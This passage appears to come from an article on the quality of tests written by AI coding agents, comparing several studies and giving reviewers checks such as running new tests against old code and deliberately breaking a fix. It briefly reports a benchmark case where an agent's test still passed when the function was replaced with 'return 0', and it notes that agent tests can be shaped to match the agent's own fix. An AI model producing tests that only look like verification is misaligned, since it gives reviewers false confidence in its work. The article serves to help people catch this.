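| Banik and colleagues | many | mostly Codex, up to July 2025 | none | most changes contain weak checks or none |
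| Jhanglani and colleagues | Python | AIDev | people's test files | more edge cases, more signs of flakiness |
| Hora and Robbes | TypeScript, JavaScript, Python | mostly Claude, 2025 | other commits, partly in the same repository | somewhat more mocks |
| Milanese and colleagues | Java | mostly Codex, Copilot and Claude Code, up to April 2026 | same repository and size | checks missing less often, no clear difference in mocks |
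| Leith | Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later | Django and Pandas | about equally good at detecting changes |

The agent makes a large difference, with a range from 18% to 67% in new files. The period matters too, and Leith attributes his better results partly to improvements in coding models in late 2025. He found AIDev too old because it contains no work by the models he wanted to study. Language affects coverage in particular, since existing tests covered more than twice as many new lines in Java as in Python.

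An unsuitable comparison group can create or hide a difference, as it did in the pooled Java results. Django and Pandas are a demanding standard for tests written by people, but Extractor is a single tool that Leith developed himself. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 commits from AIDev. It found that agents' tests were longer than people's, with more assertions and simpler logic, and that both raised coverage by similar amounts. It did not test whether the extra assertions catch more faults.

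Dautovi and Wu had a model judge the evidence in 1,454 pairs of pull requests from agents and people. The model found evidence missing more often in people's pull requests than in agents'. But its verdicts agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, and the researchers had required 80% in advance. They conclude that such a measure partly reflects how well a pull request is presented.

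### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer has both the old code and the new test, and can find out in a few minutes whether the test detects the bug. If the fix is in `stats.py` and the new tests are in `test_stats.py`, these commands are enough:

```
git checkout $(git merge-base main HEAD) -- stats.py
pytest test_stats.py
git checkout HEAD -- stats.py
```

The first command restores the version of `stats.py` from before the pull request and leaves the new tests in place. The second runs the tests, and the third brings back the fix. The commands overwrite any uncommitted changes in `stats.py`, so the reviewer should commit those first. At least one new test should fail with an error that matches the bug report. A failure caused by a missing import or function is only weak evidence that the test detects the bug.

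The reviewer can then break the fix, for example by changing `/` back to `//`, and run the tests again. The next table shows the results of both checks on four tests for the median bug.

| New test | On the old code | With the fix broken | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([1,2,3]) == 2` | pass | pass | it does not detect the bug |
| the `report` test with a mocked `median` | pass | pass | it does not detect the bug |
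| `median([1,2,3,4]) != 3` | fail | pass | it detects the bug but accepts a wrong fix |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | fail | fail | it detects the bug and this wrong fix |

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains a more realistic case. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming emails in paperless-ngx, a document manager. The test used messages that the program had already seen, and checked that the function returned 0 and made no further calls. When the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`, the test still passed, because the function was supposed to do nothing with such messages.

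The best way to check a regression test is to break the line that fixes the bug, or one close to it, and see whether the test fails. Leith describes an Extractor test for code that handles uppercase and lowercase text separately. The test checked only the uppercase part, yet it detected more than half of the automatically generated mutants, because nearly all the mutants changed the surrounding code. A single deliberate mistake in the lowercase part would have shown that the test didn't check it.

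*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls such deliberate mistakes "falsification tests" and describes them as especially important when one agent writes both the code and its tests. The programs mutmut and cosmic-ray can create them automatically for Python, and an agent can suggest where to make them. Running the tests against many of them takes time, so a reviewer of a small fix may prefer to make one or two by hand.

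Running a test on the old code can also flag sound tests and miss defective ones. Leith inspected eight Extractor tests that this check had flagged and found that four were sound. Five other tests had failed on the old code, as they should, but were still defective. Three of those five had failed only because the function they tested did not exist yet.

Reviewers can find some problems without running any code. Milanese and colleagues suggest checking whether a modified test still contains an assertion and, if a pull request only adds tests, which part of the code they exercise. Reviewers should also compare the test's expected value with the bug report, because a test such as `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` can match the agent's fix instead of the correct behavior, and neither running it on the old code nor breaking the fix would reveal this.
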